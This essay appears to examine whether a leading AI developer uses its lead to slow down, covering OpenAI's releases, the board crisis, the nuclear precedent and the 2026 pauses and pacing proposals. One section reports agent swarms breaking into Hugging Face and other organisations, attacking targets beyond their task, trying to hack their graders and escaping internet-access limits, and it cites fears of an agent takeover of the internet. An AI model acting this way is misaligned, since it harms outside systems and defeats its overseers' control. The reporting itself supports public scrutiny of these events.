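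People who want to go faster also need fewer supporters than people who want to slow down. A handful of people with investors can start a rival, but those who want a slowdown have to persuade whoever runs the company. If they leave instead, the work continues, as the Manhattan Project did after Joseph Rotblat left.

A dominant AI leader seems to face a more serious threat from employees leaving than from competition between its teams. Managers can end that competition by changing how they award computing power and promotions, and Google and Tencent both decided that internal rivalry was getting in the way of their AI work. But managers can't stop employees from leaving, and a slowdown that lasted for years would give impatient staff time to build a competitor.

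## OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT

For about a year from March 2023, no company offered a better model than OpenAI's GPT-4. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had said it feared a race without time for safety precautions and had promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to human-level AI first. If a long lead makes a developer more careful, OpenAI's actions between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 should show that care.

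### How long the lead was

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. No other developer offered a better model until February 2024, about 18 months after the training ended, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's actual lead was shorter, because Google and Anthropic had chatbots that they had not released.

A leader 12 months ahead that halves its speed stays in front for two years, according to the formula for how long a lead lasts. But OpenAI could only guess at its lead. Nobody could tell in March 2023 that rivals would need a year to match GPT-4, and Google had far more money and researchers than OpenAI.

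### Two weeks in November

In 2022 OpenAI had several chatbot projects and no firm plan to release any of them. According to a Reuters report carried by Inside Retail, some employees were building a "super-assistant", while John Schulman, a co-founder, worked separately on a chat interface. Managers considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November Sam Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and he told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. Four people described these events to Reuters, and one recalled, "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

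Earlier reports are consistent with this account. The New York Times wrote in February 2023 that some executives feared a rival would upstage them with its own chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. They also hoped that releasing an older model would bring in feedback for improving GPT-4. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel gave a similar account in The Atlantic that November. All three reports rely on unnamed insiders and may share some of the same sources.

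OpenAI's managers have explained the launch differently. In *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), Greg Brockman, the company's president, says that early testers didn't know what to talk to the chatbot about, so OpenAI tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions. It lacked the right data and released the general chatbot almost as a last resort. Forbes, quoted in Willison (2025), reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn but changed its mind in November, after the alternatives failed to catch on inside the company and tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI.

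In a podcast by OpenAI (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the team wanted feedback and data as quickly as possible and treated the approaching holidays as a deadline. *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of another interview, explains that feedback mattered because OpenAI sold its models to developers, whose apps broke when a model changed, and heard from the people using those apps only secondhand. Neither Turley nor Mark Chen, the chief research officer, mentioned Anthropic when they described the launch on the OpenAI podcast.

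These accounts can all be true. The wish for feedback explains why OpenAI wanted to release a chatbot, but not why it stopped waiting for March. The rumour about Anthropic explains the date, and the holidays explain it less convincingly.

Anthropic did have a chatbot, Claude, but was holding it back for safety research and did not launch it until March 2023. Altman seems to have been right that a rival chatbot existed but wrong about how soon Anthropic would release it, although Anthropic might have done so earlier if ChatGPT had not appeared.

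OpenAI expected little from the launch. When some employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, the highest guess was 100,000, according to Hao and Warzel (quoted in Willison, 2023). A million people tried it within five days. Chen describes doubts about whether the chatbot was good enough, not whether it was dangerous. As Chen remembers it, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before the launch and found only about five of the answers acceptable.

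OpenAI had already offered the underlying model, GPT-3.5, for months, so it rushed the release of a product rather than the development of AI. Executives who expected a small audience may have seen little harm in rushing, but they still hurried to beat a rival when there seemed to be little to gain.

The launch also made OpenAI's rivals hurry. Google reportedly declared an internal "code red" and released its chatbot Bard in March 2023. According to an article on the AI Now Institute's website, ChatGPT probably pushed other companies to deploy their models. In the article, the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, calls the competition "a race to the bottom".

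ChatGPT's release also surprised OpenAI's board. According to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, former board member Shivon Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Many safety staff didn't know about the launch either, according to Hao and Warzel. OpenAI could have told them in an email, so fear of Anthropic cannot explain why it didn't.

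Zilis was a witness in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused the company and Altman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial in the spring of 2026 put much of OpenAI's internal history on record, but many of the people involved had a stake in it. Musk owns a competing AI company. Zilis works for another of his companies and is the mother of four of his children. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, have both founded their own AI companies. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used their testimony to attack Altman's credibility, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it.

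### Fast and slow in 2023

OpenAI did not do everything at the speed of the ChatGPT launch.

| Date | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Fast: about two weeks after Altman's order |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches a Bing chatbot that runs on GPT-4 | Fast: five weeks before OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Slow: seven months after training ended |
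| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI announces plug-ins for ChatGPT | Fast: nine days after GPT-4 |
| April 2023 | Altman says OpenAI is not training GPT-5 | Slow |
| July 2023 | OpenAI promises computing power for long-term safety research | Slow: a four-year plan, dropped after ten months |
| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo | Fast: witnesses dispute how Altman handled its safety review |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | Fast: about a week of safety testing |

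OpenAI says it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it, and that more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour. Some of this work took place while the company was rushing out ChatGPT. Altman's belief in gradual release explains fairly well why OpenAI treated the two releases differently. He thinks society should meet AI in small steps and have time to adjust, and GPT-4 was a large step, while GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was already familiar. *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a 2023 profile, reports that he had no regrets about releasing ChatGPT and regarded it as a public service. A leader who believes in gradual release has no reason to use a lead to delay every release. But this belief doesn't explain why ChatGPT had to come out within two weeks.

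GPT-4 reached some of the public early because of Microsoft. Particle News reports that Murati testified that Microsoft had a period of exclusive rights to build OpenAI's technology into its products before wider release. OpenAI was the leader in AI, but Microsoft, its partner, was far behind in search and urgently wanted to catch up. Bing had about 3% of the search market and Google more than 90%, and search earned Google $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022. The Bing chatbot soon threatened some users and declared its love to a New York Times journalist, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

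Before that, Microsoft had tried GPT-4 in India without waiting for a required safety review. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts this among the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman. OpenAI's months of testing were therefore less complete than its own account suggests.

OpenAI also needed money. Documents that Kahn saw projected less than $30 million of revenue for 2022 against expenses of about $545 million. OpenAI forecast revenue of $1 billion for 2024. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more. In return, it would get 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its total investment of $13 billion, and then 49% until it had made $92 billion. OpenAI says it was a coincidence that it launched ChatGPT while it was raising money.

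OpenAI rushed to charge for ChatGPT partly because it kept crashing when too many people wanted to use it. In an interview quoted by Willison, Turley recalls having "this kind of panic attack" about the need to start charging. He settled on $20 a month after posting a four-question survey on a chat site.

Plug-ins let ChatGPT search the web, run computer code and use other companies' services. OpenAI first gave them to a small group of users, which is consistent with gradual release. Pressure from a close rival doesn't explain the timing well, since GPT-4 had no equal that month. Revenue is a better explanation, because plug-ins would have made ChatGPT a place where other companies did business.

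#### Whether OpenAI paced itself

Shortly after GPT-4 appeared, more than a thousand technology experts signed an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on certain AI research, according to WNYC Studios' *The Creator of ChatGPT on the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*. The letter targeted systems more powerful than GPT-4. In April, Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time.

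The gap between OpenAI's training runs for GPT-4 and its next frontier model looks more like pacing than anything else the company did in this period. Altman said in November 2023 that work on GPT-5 had begun, but OpenAI did not announce until May 2024 that it had recently started training its next frontier model. If both statements were accurate, OpenAI went well over a year without training a successor to GPT-4.

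A shortage of chips could have produced the same gap. Turley said OpenAI ran out of chips soon after it launched ChatGPT, and a much larger model would have needed a much larger data centre. OpenAI also kept looking for other kinds of advances. It released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and must have been working on the method long before. Altman told the MIT audience that OpenAI was doing other things with GPT-4 that raised safety issues. If OpenAI had paused for safety, it would probably have given its safety researchers more chips while it waited, so the history of one research team is a useful check.

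### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to that (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

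OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. According to one of Kahn's sources, it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. According to the summary *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, *The New Yorker* found in 2026 that the team had received 1% to 2%, often on the oldest hardware. On the third reading, the most favorable to OpenAI, the company had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team in May 2024. However, managers had routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between the quarterly budget rounds.

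The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it was smaller than it sounded. If the company's total tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

Even the most generous version of the promise would have reduced OpenAI's lead only slightly. Under the earlier formula for a follower with less computing power, a company that gives up a fifth of its computing power loses only three or four weeks of its lead, if computing power grows fivefold and efficiency improves three- to tenfold each year. OpenAI was about a year ahead when it made the promise.

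Competition for chips inside the company therefore explains the refusals better than fear of a rival does, since ChatGPT and the research on new models needed the same chips. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever lost his influence, because nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue for its share. One source said the team had been short of chips from the start.

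OpenAI also had a principled argument for doing less of this work. When Leike resigned, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman replied that safety work should match the stakes of each new model, and put more weight on rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop than on theories about future models. That view follows from a belief in gradual release, and it also favours research that helps the company sell its next product.

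OpenAI moved the team's roughly 25 members to other research groups. Holmes saw possible merit in this in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority. Sutskever testified in 2026 that the team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

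### The board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year by then. That dates them roughly to the launch of ChatGPT.

Several of the complaints were about safety reviews. According to the summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, Altman assured the board that safety panels had approved certain features of GPT-4 when they had not, and did not tell the board about Microsoft's release in India. Murati testified that Altman was untruthful about whether a new model needed a review by the company's deployment safety board, which assesses risky releases. Tasha McCauley, another former board member, testified that he had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, according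 to Sarkari Forms. Musk's lawyer claimed that OpenAI released this model with no safety review, Piedmont Exedra reports, but this was not a finding of the court.

Others deny that safety was the reason for the dismissal. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days after Altman's removal, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. The two explanations are related, because a board can slow a company down only if it knows what the company is about to release.

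If the accusations about GPT-4 Turbo are accurate, OpenAI did what it is accused of without pressure from a close rival, since GPT-4 was still ahead of every other company's model. But OpenAI had set a date for its first conference for developers, who were paying customers, and wanted something to announce there. Google had also said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, so a challenger was coming.

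During the crisis, the directors spoke to Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic under his leadership, but a former OpenAI executive said in a deposition that they considered the idea only "extremely briefly", Inside Retail reports. News of it infuriated many OpenAI employees. A merger would have removed a rival, and it would have been broadly in line with the charter's promise to stop competing with a careful project. But in 2019 Microsoft had obtained the power to block mergers, according to a *New Yorker* passage quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, felt that this betrayed most of the charter. He recalled that Altman denied the clause existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

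Altman returned within days, after Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had offered to hire him and most of the staff had threatened to follow. Murati supported his return despite her complaints, because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The employees also had money at stake, because the company was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The board had the legal power to replace the chief executive, but it could not use that power against both the staff and Microsoft.

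### GPT-4o

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that July that the safety team had felt pressured to finish testing in about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. Leike resigned two days after the launch. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities for quite some time", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

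Claude 3 Opus had already overtaken GPT-4 by then, and the date suggests that OpenAI wanted to get ahead of Google's announcements. In this case, unlike most, fear of a rival is the best explanation, and the fear was reasonable.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months and GPT-4o, which it released after losing the lead, for about a week. This contrast supports the argument for a single leader, but less strongly than it appears to, because GPT-4o was a much smaller advance on its predecessor than GPT-4 had been and so needed less testing. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 before it could know how far ahead it was. During the year when it clearly led, its handling of the review of GPT-4 Turbo became one of the complaints against Altman.

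### Whether OpenAI had any slack

A critic can argue from this record that OpenAI was a year ahead and wasted that time on products. Its defenders can reply that the lead was never secure, so the company had no time to spare.

OpenAI's defenders have a good case that its rivals looked threatening from inside the company. Google had invented the Transformer, could train its own large models and released Gemini in December 2023. Anthropic's founders knew how OpenAI had built GPT-3. OpenAI was losing money and depended on Microsoft for its chips. Reuters estimates that Anthropic took about three years to catch up, but nobody at OpenAI could have counted on it taking that long. A company in this position could reasonably refuse to stop for a year.

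An insecure lead is a much weaker excuse for neglecting precautions that would barely have slowed OpenAI down. The company could have told its board about ChatGPT in an afternoon. A review of GPT-4 Turbo would probably have taken weeks, and the most generous version of the Superalignment promise would have delayed progress by about a month. Together these might have shortened the lead by two months, so even a company only six months ahead would have stayed four months ahead. Altman's statement about GPT-5 doesn't suggest panic either, since it showed his rivals that they had time to catch up.

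Fear of rivals mostly explains when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4o. How it treated safety work between those launches had more to do with revenue, Microsoft and the competition for chips. With a more secure lead, OpenAI might therefore have launched them later, but there is little sign that it would have given the Superalignment team the chips it was due.

### The "code red" of December 2025

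By late 2025 a rival had actually passed OpenAI. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and it scored 153.4 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released five days earlier, scored 149.8. The gap equals about three months of progress at the recent rate, although the margins of error overlap. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, publicly switched to Gemini, according to the notes to an episode of BG2Pod.

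On 1 December Altman declared a "code red", a phrase Google had reportedly used about ChatGPT three years earlier. According to press reports of his memo, he told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. It scored 153.8, slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro, but the gap was too small to show which model was better.

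The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had turned down employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the company had been working on the model for months and that the code red was not why it came out that week. Accounts of ChatGPT's release had differed in the same way, with insiders describing it as rushed and the company describing it as planned.

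In November 2022 OpenAI had heard only a rumour and had the stronger GPT-4 in reserve, while in December 2025 it was responding to a better model that anyone could use. Both times, Altman gave an order and a release followed within about two weeks. The projects he postponed in 2025 also show that some of the company's slack had gone into advertising and shopping, and OpenAI could take people away from that work when it needed to move faster.

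## Cases in which a leader held back

OpenAI spent most of the year it led working on products, but some organisations at or near the front have stopped work or withheld a finished system. A few slowed development, while the others only delayed a release.

### Few bombs, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a far more secure lead than any AI developer has had. For the first half of that time it added few bombs to its stock. The government released the official figures decades later:

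| End of year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | about 50 |
| 1949 | about 170 |

The stock was even weaker than these numbers suggest. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, visited Los Alamos in early 1947 and concluded that perhaps one bomb would have worked.

The United States made atomic bombs slowly after the Second World War because of practical problems, and caution played little part. Many of the scientists went home, and Congress took until the summer of 1946 to settle who would run the programme. Engineers feared that the reactors that made plutonium were wearing out, and shut down one of the three to keep it in reserve. Technicians assembled each bomb by hand, and the part that started the chain reaction decayed within months. In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs, but only once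 a system of international control was working, and it continued production during the talks.

During the war, a closed reactor would have been an emergency for the United States, but in 1946 officials could tolerate one because they thought the Soviet Union needed years to build a bomb. This is good evidence that a long lead relieves pressure, though the country used the relief to demobilise rather than to take more care with the weapon.

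The pressure returned, and the United States sped up its bomb production, before the American monopoly ended. In the spring of 1948 the United States tested designs that needed less uranium and plutonium for each bomb, and in June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The American stockpile grew thirteenfold between the end of 1947 and the end of 1949. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, too late to explain much of that growth.

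The slow years did not cause the United States to lose its nuclear monopoly. How long the monopoly lasted depended on the speed of the Soviet programme, which a larger American stockpile would not have delayed.

### Two chatbots that stayed inside

Google announced its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021 but didn't let the general public use the technology until it opened Bard in March 2023. Before then, it offered only a limited demonstration. Google probably had the best chatbot of any company for part of that time. Managers worried about false and offensive answers, and after ChatGPT appeared, they told staff that Google had more reputation to lose than a small company. Google also had the reason to wait that Arrow described, because a chatbot that answers questions directly might replace searches that earn advertising revenue.

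Google delayed the release of LaMDA but continued to train larger language models, including PaLM in 2022. Two of LaMDA's main developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, grew impatient and left in 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.AI. Google stopped holding back after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but it did not regain the lead until 2025. Releasing LaMDA earlier might not have kept Google ahead, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT.

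Anthropic had a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and released it in March 2023. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the delay as a costly signal, an action that a company would lose too much by taking unless it meant what it said. In the paper's interpretation, Anthropic gave up customers and attention by letting another company launch first, to show that it would not start a rush. Helen Toner, one of the paper's three authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

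Anthropic made a real sacrifice by holding back, but a signal also has to reach the people it is meant for. According to Hao and Warzel in The Atlantic, OpenAI's leaders heard only rumours of an Anthropic chatbot, and they hurried to beat it. They could not see that Anthropic was holding back. Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic could no longer prevent a rush by waiting, and it released Claude about three and a half months later.

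Claude's delay is also weak evidence about how leaders behave. Anthropic was probably not ahead, since OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Anthropic also held back a product rather than its research.

### Mythos

Anthropic was closer to being a leader in the spring of 2026. In April it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

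Anthropic ended the wait in June by releasing Fable 5, which had stronger protections, to the public. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro matched it on Epoch AI's index. This is consistent with Amodei's account that Anthropic lost its lead, but he is assessing his own company's sacrifice, and outsiders can't check how far ahead Mythos was in February.

For the argument about a single leader, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos is the best example of a company giving up an advantage it believed it had. But Anthropic restricted other people's use of the model and could still use it in its own work. A company that keeps its best coding model to itself may even gain on its rivals in research. The restriction also gave Chinese laboratories less to distil.

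### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In September an OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access during training.

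Both companies stopped some of their work:

| Company and start | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, late September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools | Until shortly before 17 November |
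| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good; GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported the Anthropic pause in the second row. Every decision in the table except the one on GPT-6.1 slowed development itself, at least in part, unlike Google's in 2021 and Anthropic's in 2022. OpenAI also redirected engineers. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

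#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The second pause lasted at most seven and a half weeks. With the two weeks in August, the total is at most nine and a half weeks, less than a fifth of the year.

*Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the September pause had a "real competitive cost". That disadvantage is hard to see in the results, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days after Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and matched it on Epoch AI's index. One reason may be that OpenAI's closest rival had also paused over the summer, so neither gained a lead as long as the other's pause. The companies didn't have to negotiate this, because similar accidents frightened them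 both at about the same time.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed progress even less. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", Bloomberg reports. Nearly two months later, the company released a better model. It scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) notes that it is also OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. Its release may therefore accelerate the race more than releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have.

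These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for weeks even when its lead is short. They are weaker evidence of patience, because a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop whether or not it has rivals.

#### Anthropic's delay in November

*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the company's latest delay, which is six weeks long. Anthropic wants to improve its alignment work and the protection of its model weights before it trains the next generation, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to these tasks. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The median leading model has stayed on top for about seven weeks, so a company could lose first place by delaying this long.

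Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continue during the delay, and that Anthropic has postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one. Amodei acknowledges that the smaller projects will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

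Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus as a risk to investors, and five weeks later described it as safety leadership. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The products on sale that autumn still arrived on time. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but an index provider was adding them that day, which forced some funds to buy.

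Anthropic's delay is short and probably genuine. The company was near the front when it chose to wait but had no secure lead, so the length of its lead can't explain the choice. Its large cash reserve, its founders' control of the votes and its fear of the next generation of models explain it better. It is too early to say whether Anthropic will lose its position because of the delay.

### Promises that depend on a lead

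A promise to slow down when ahead would turn the argument for a single leader into a company rule. Anthropic has come closest to making such a promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous, used to promise a pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

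Three policies from OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to rivals, but none requires the company to slow down because it is ahead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that was ahead of it. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and judged that this would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that it might not adopt the rules unless other developers adopted similar ones.

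Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant, and it has little evidence for that judgment. If "significant" means three months, and errors in its estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two months, Anthropic would need a best guess of about 5.6 months to be 90% sure that it has such a lead. The public models of the top American companies are weeks apart, so a company applying that standard would almost never conclude that its lead was significant.

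The company also has a reason to give different people different answers about the size of its lead, because a large lead attracts customers and investors but, under this policy, obliges the company to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more broadly that the industry should not police itself, and points out that Amodei proposed a slower pace when his company was winning and preparing to sell shares.

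The months when Anthropic held back Mythos are a partial test. Amodei later said that the company had a lead of several months at the time, and its new policy was in force for most of that period. Anthropic delayed the model's release, but nothing in his account suggests that it slowed development. This does not prove that Anthropic broke its promise, because it also had to judge whether the danger was great enough for a pause and whether a lead of several months was significant.

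In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop too, according to Fortune (2026). In November it delayed training unilaterally, without such an agreement or a clear lead, which was more cautious than its promises required. But a company can abandon a voluntary delay as easily as it adopted one, so the delay gives the public less assurance than a rule would.

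### The proposals for pacing

Amodei called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He thinks extra time would have been of little use in 2023, because models were too weak to show the faults that matter, but that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, OpenAI lost little by not using its lead for safety in 2023, and a leader should use its lead shortly before models become dangerous. The position is reasonable, but it also suits Amodei's company, Anthropic, which has grown in the years since 2023.

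Amodei proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, developers in democratic countries would agree on standards and a pace, and governments would then seek agreement with China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation. He also described a tension in Anthropic's strategy: a leading company has more influence on others' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

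The table shows which of the six pressures on a leader each of the main measures could ease.

| Measure | Could ease | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Misjudged rivals, competition between teams | New methods, copying, a shrinking lead, revenue |
| A compulsory wait before new models do AI research | A shrinking lead and lost revenue, among American companies | Misjudged rivals, new methods, copying, competition between teams |
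| A common limit on pre-training | Misjudged rivals, a shrinking lead | New methods, copying, revenue, competition between teams |
| The White House Accord | Competition between teams, slightly | The other five |
| An agreement with China | Misjudged rivals, a shrinking lead | New methods, copying, revenue, competition between teams |

#### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei wants them to publish their main findings without edits by the company, according to 24 часа's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI followed.

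OpenAI has said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. An evaluator working in several companies could address this problem by confirming that they had all slowed down, without revealing their secrets. The evaluator could also tell a company whether its lead was significant. A team would find it harder to skip a test if an outsider was watching.

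In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the evaluators have less access than the companies promised. Even companies with no misconduct to hide have valuable methods to protect. An evaluator can report that a company is going fast, but cannot slow it down.

#### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Anthropic is trying out a rule that requires it to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

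Anthropic released its last three Fable models about 77 days apart. If it finishes new frontier models at the same rate, a 14-day wait keeps each one out of capability research for 18% of the time before its successor arrives. A 60-day wait would keep it out for 78% of that time, and a 90-day wait would last longer than the whole interval, so researchers would always be working with an older model.

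A leader's most serious reason to hurry is the hope that automated research will make a lead of weeks permanent. A wait of that length would weaken this reason, but only among companies that obeyed the rule. The rule also depends on the line between safety research and capability research, which Anthropic now draws for itself. Tech Trenches compares it to an unenforced instruction that a company gives itself.

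#### OpenAI's measure

Also in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits tied to a measure of pre-training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes the measure, log-perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens (words or parts of words) that actually come next, its score is

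L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

so a lower score is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in this formula, a score of L means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−L. On the company's own computer code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, or 37%, and GPT-4 about 0.91, or 40%. A recent model that produced important results in mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further surprising abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability passes 50%.

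Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Publishing scores would also show companies where their rivals stand, information that OpenAI admits is commercially sensitive. That could calm a leader that overestimates its rivals, but could alarm companies that discover they are level with each other.

The measure leaves out gains made after pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi), the published scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet on Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 scored 153.8 and GPT-4 scored 125.8, a gap of about two years of progress at the recent rate. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed OpenAI to develop its reasoning models. Such a limit would also miss an entirely different method, such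 as world models, and a follower could acquire abilities by distillation without improving its own score.

Microsoft's AI chief objects that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki concedes the difficulty. He has not set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Reuters found the proposal also doesn't specify the milestone or who would verify it.

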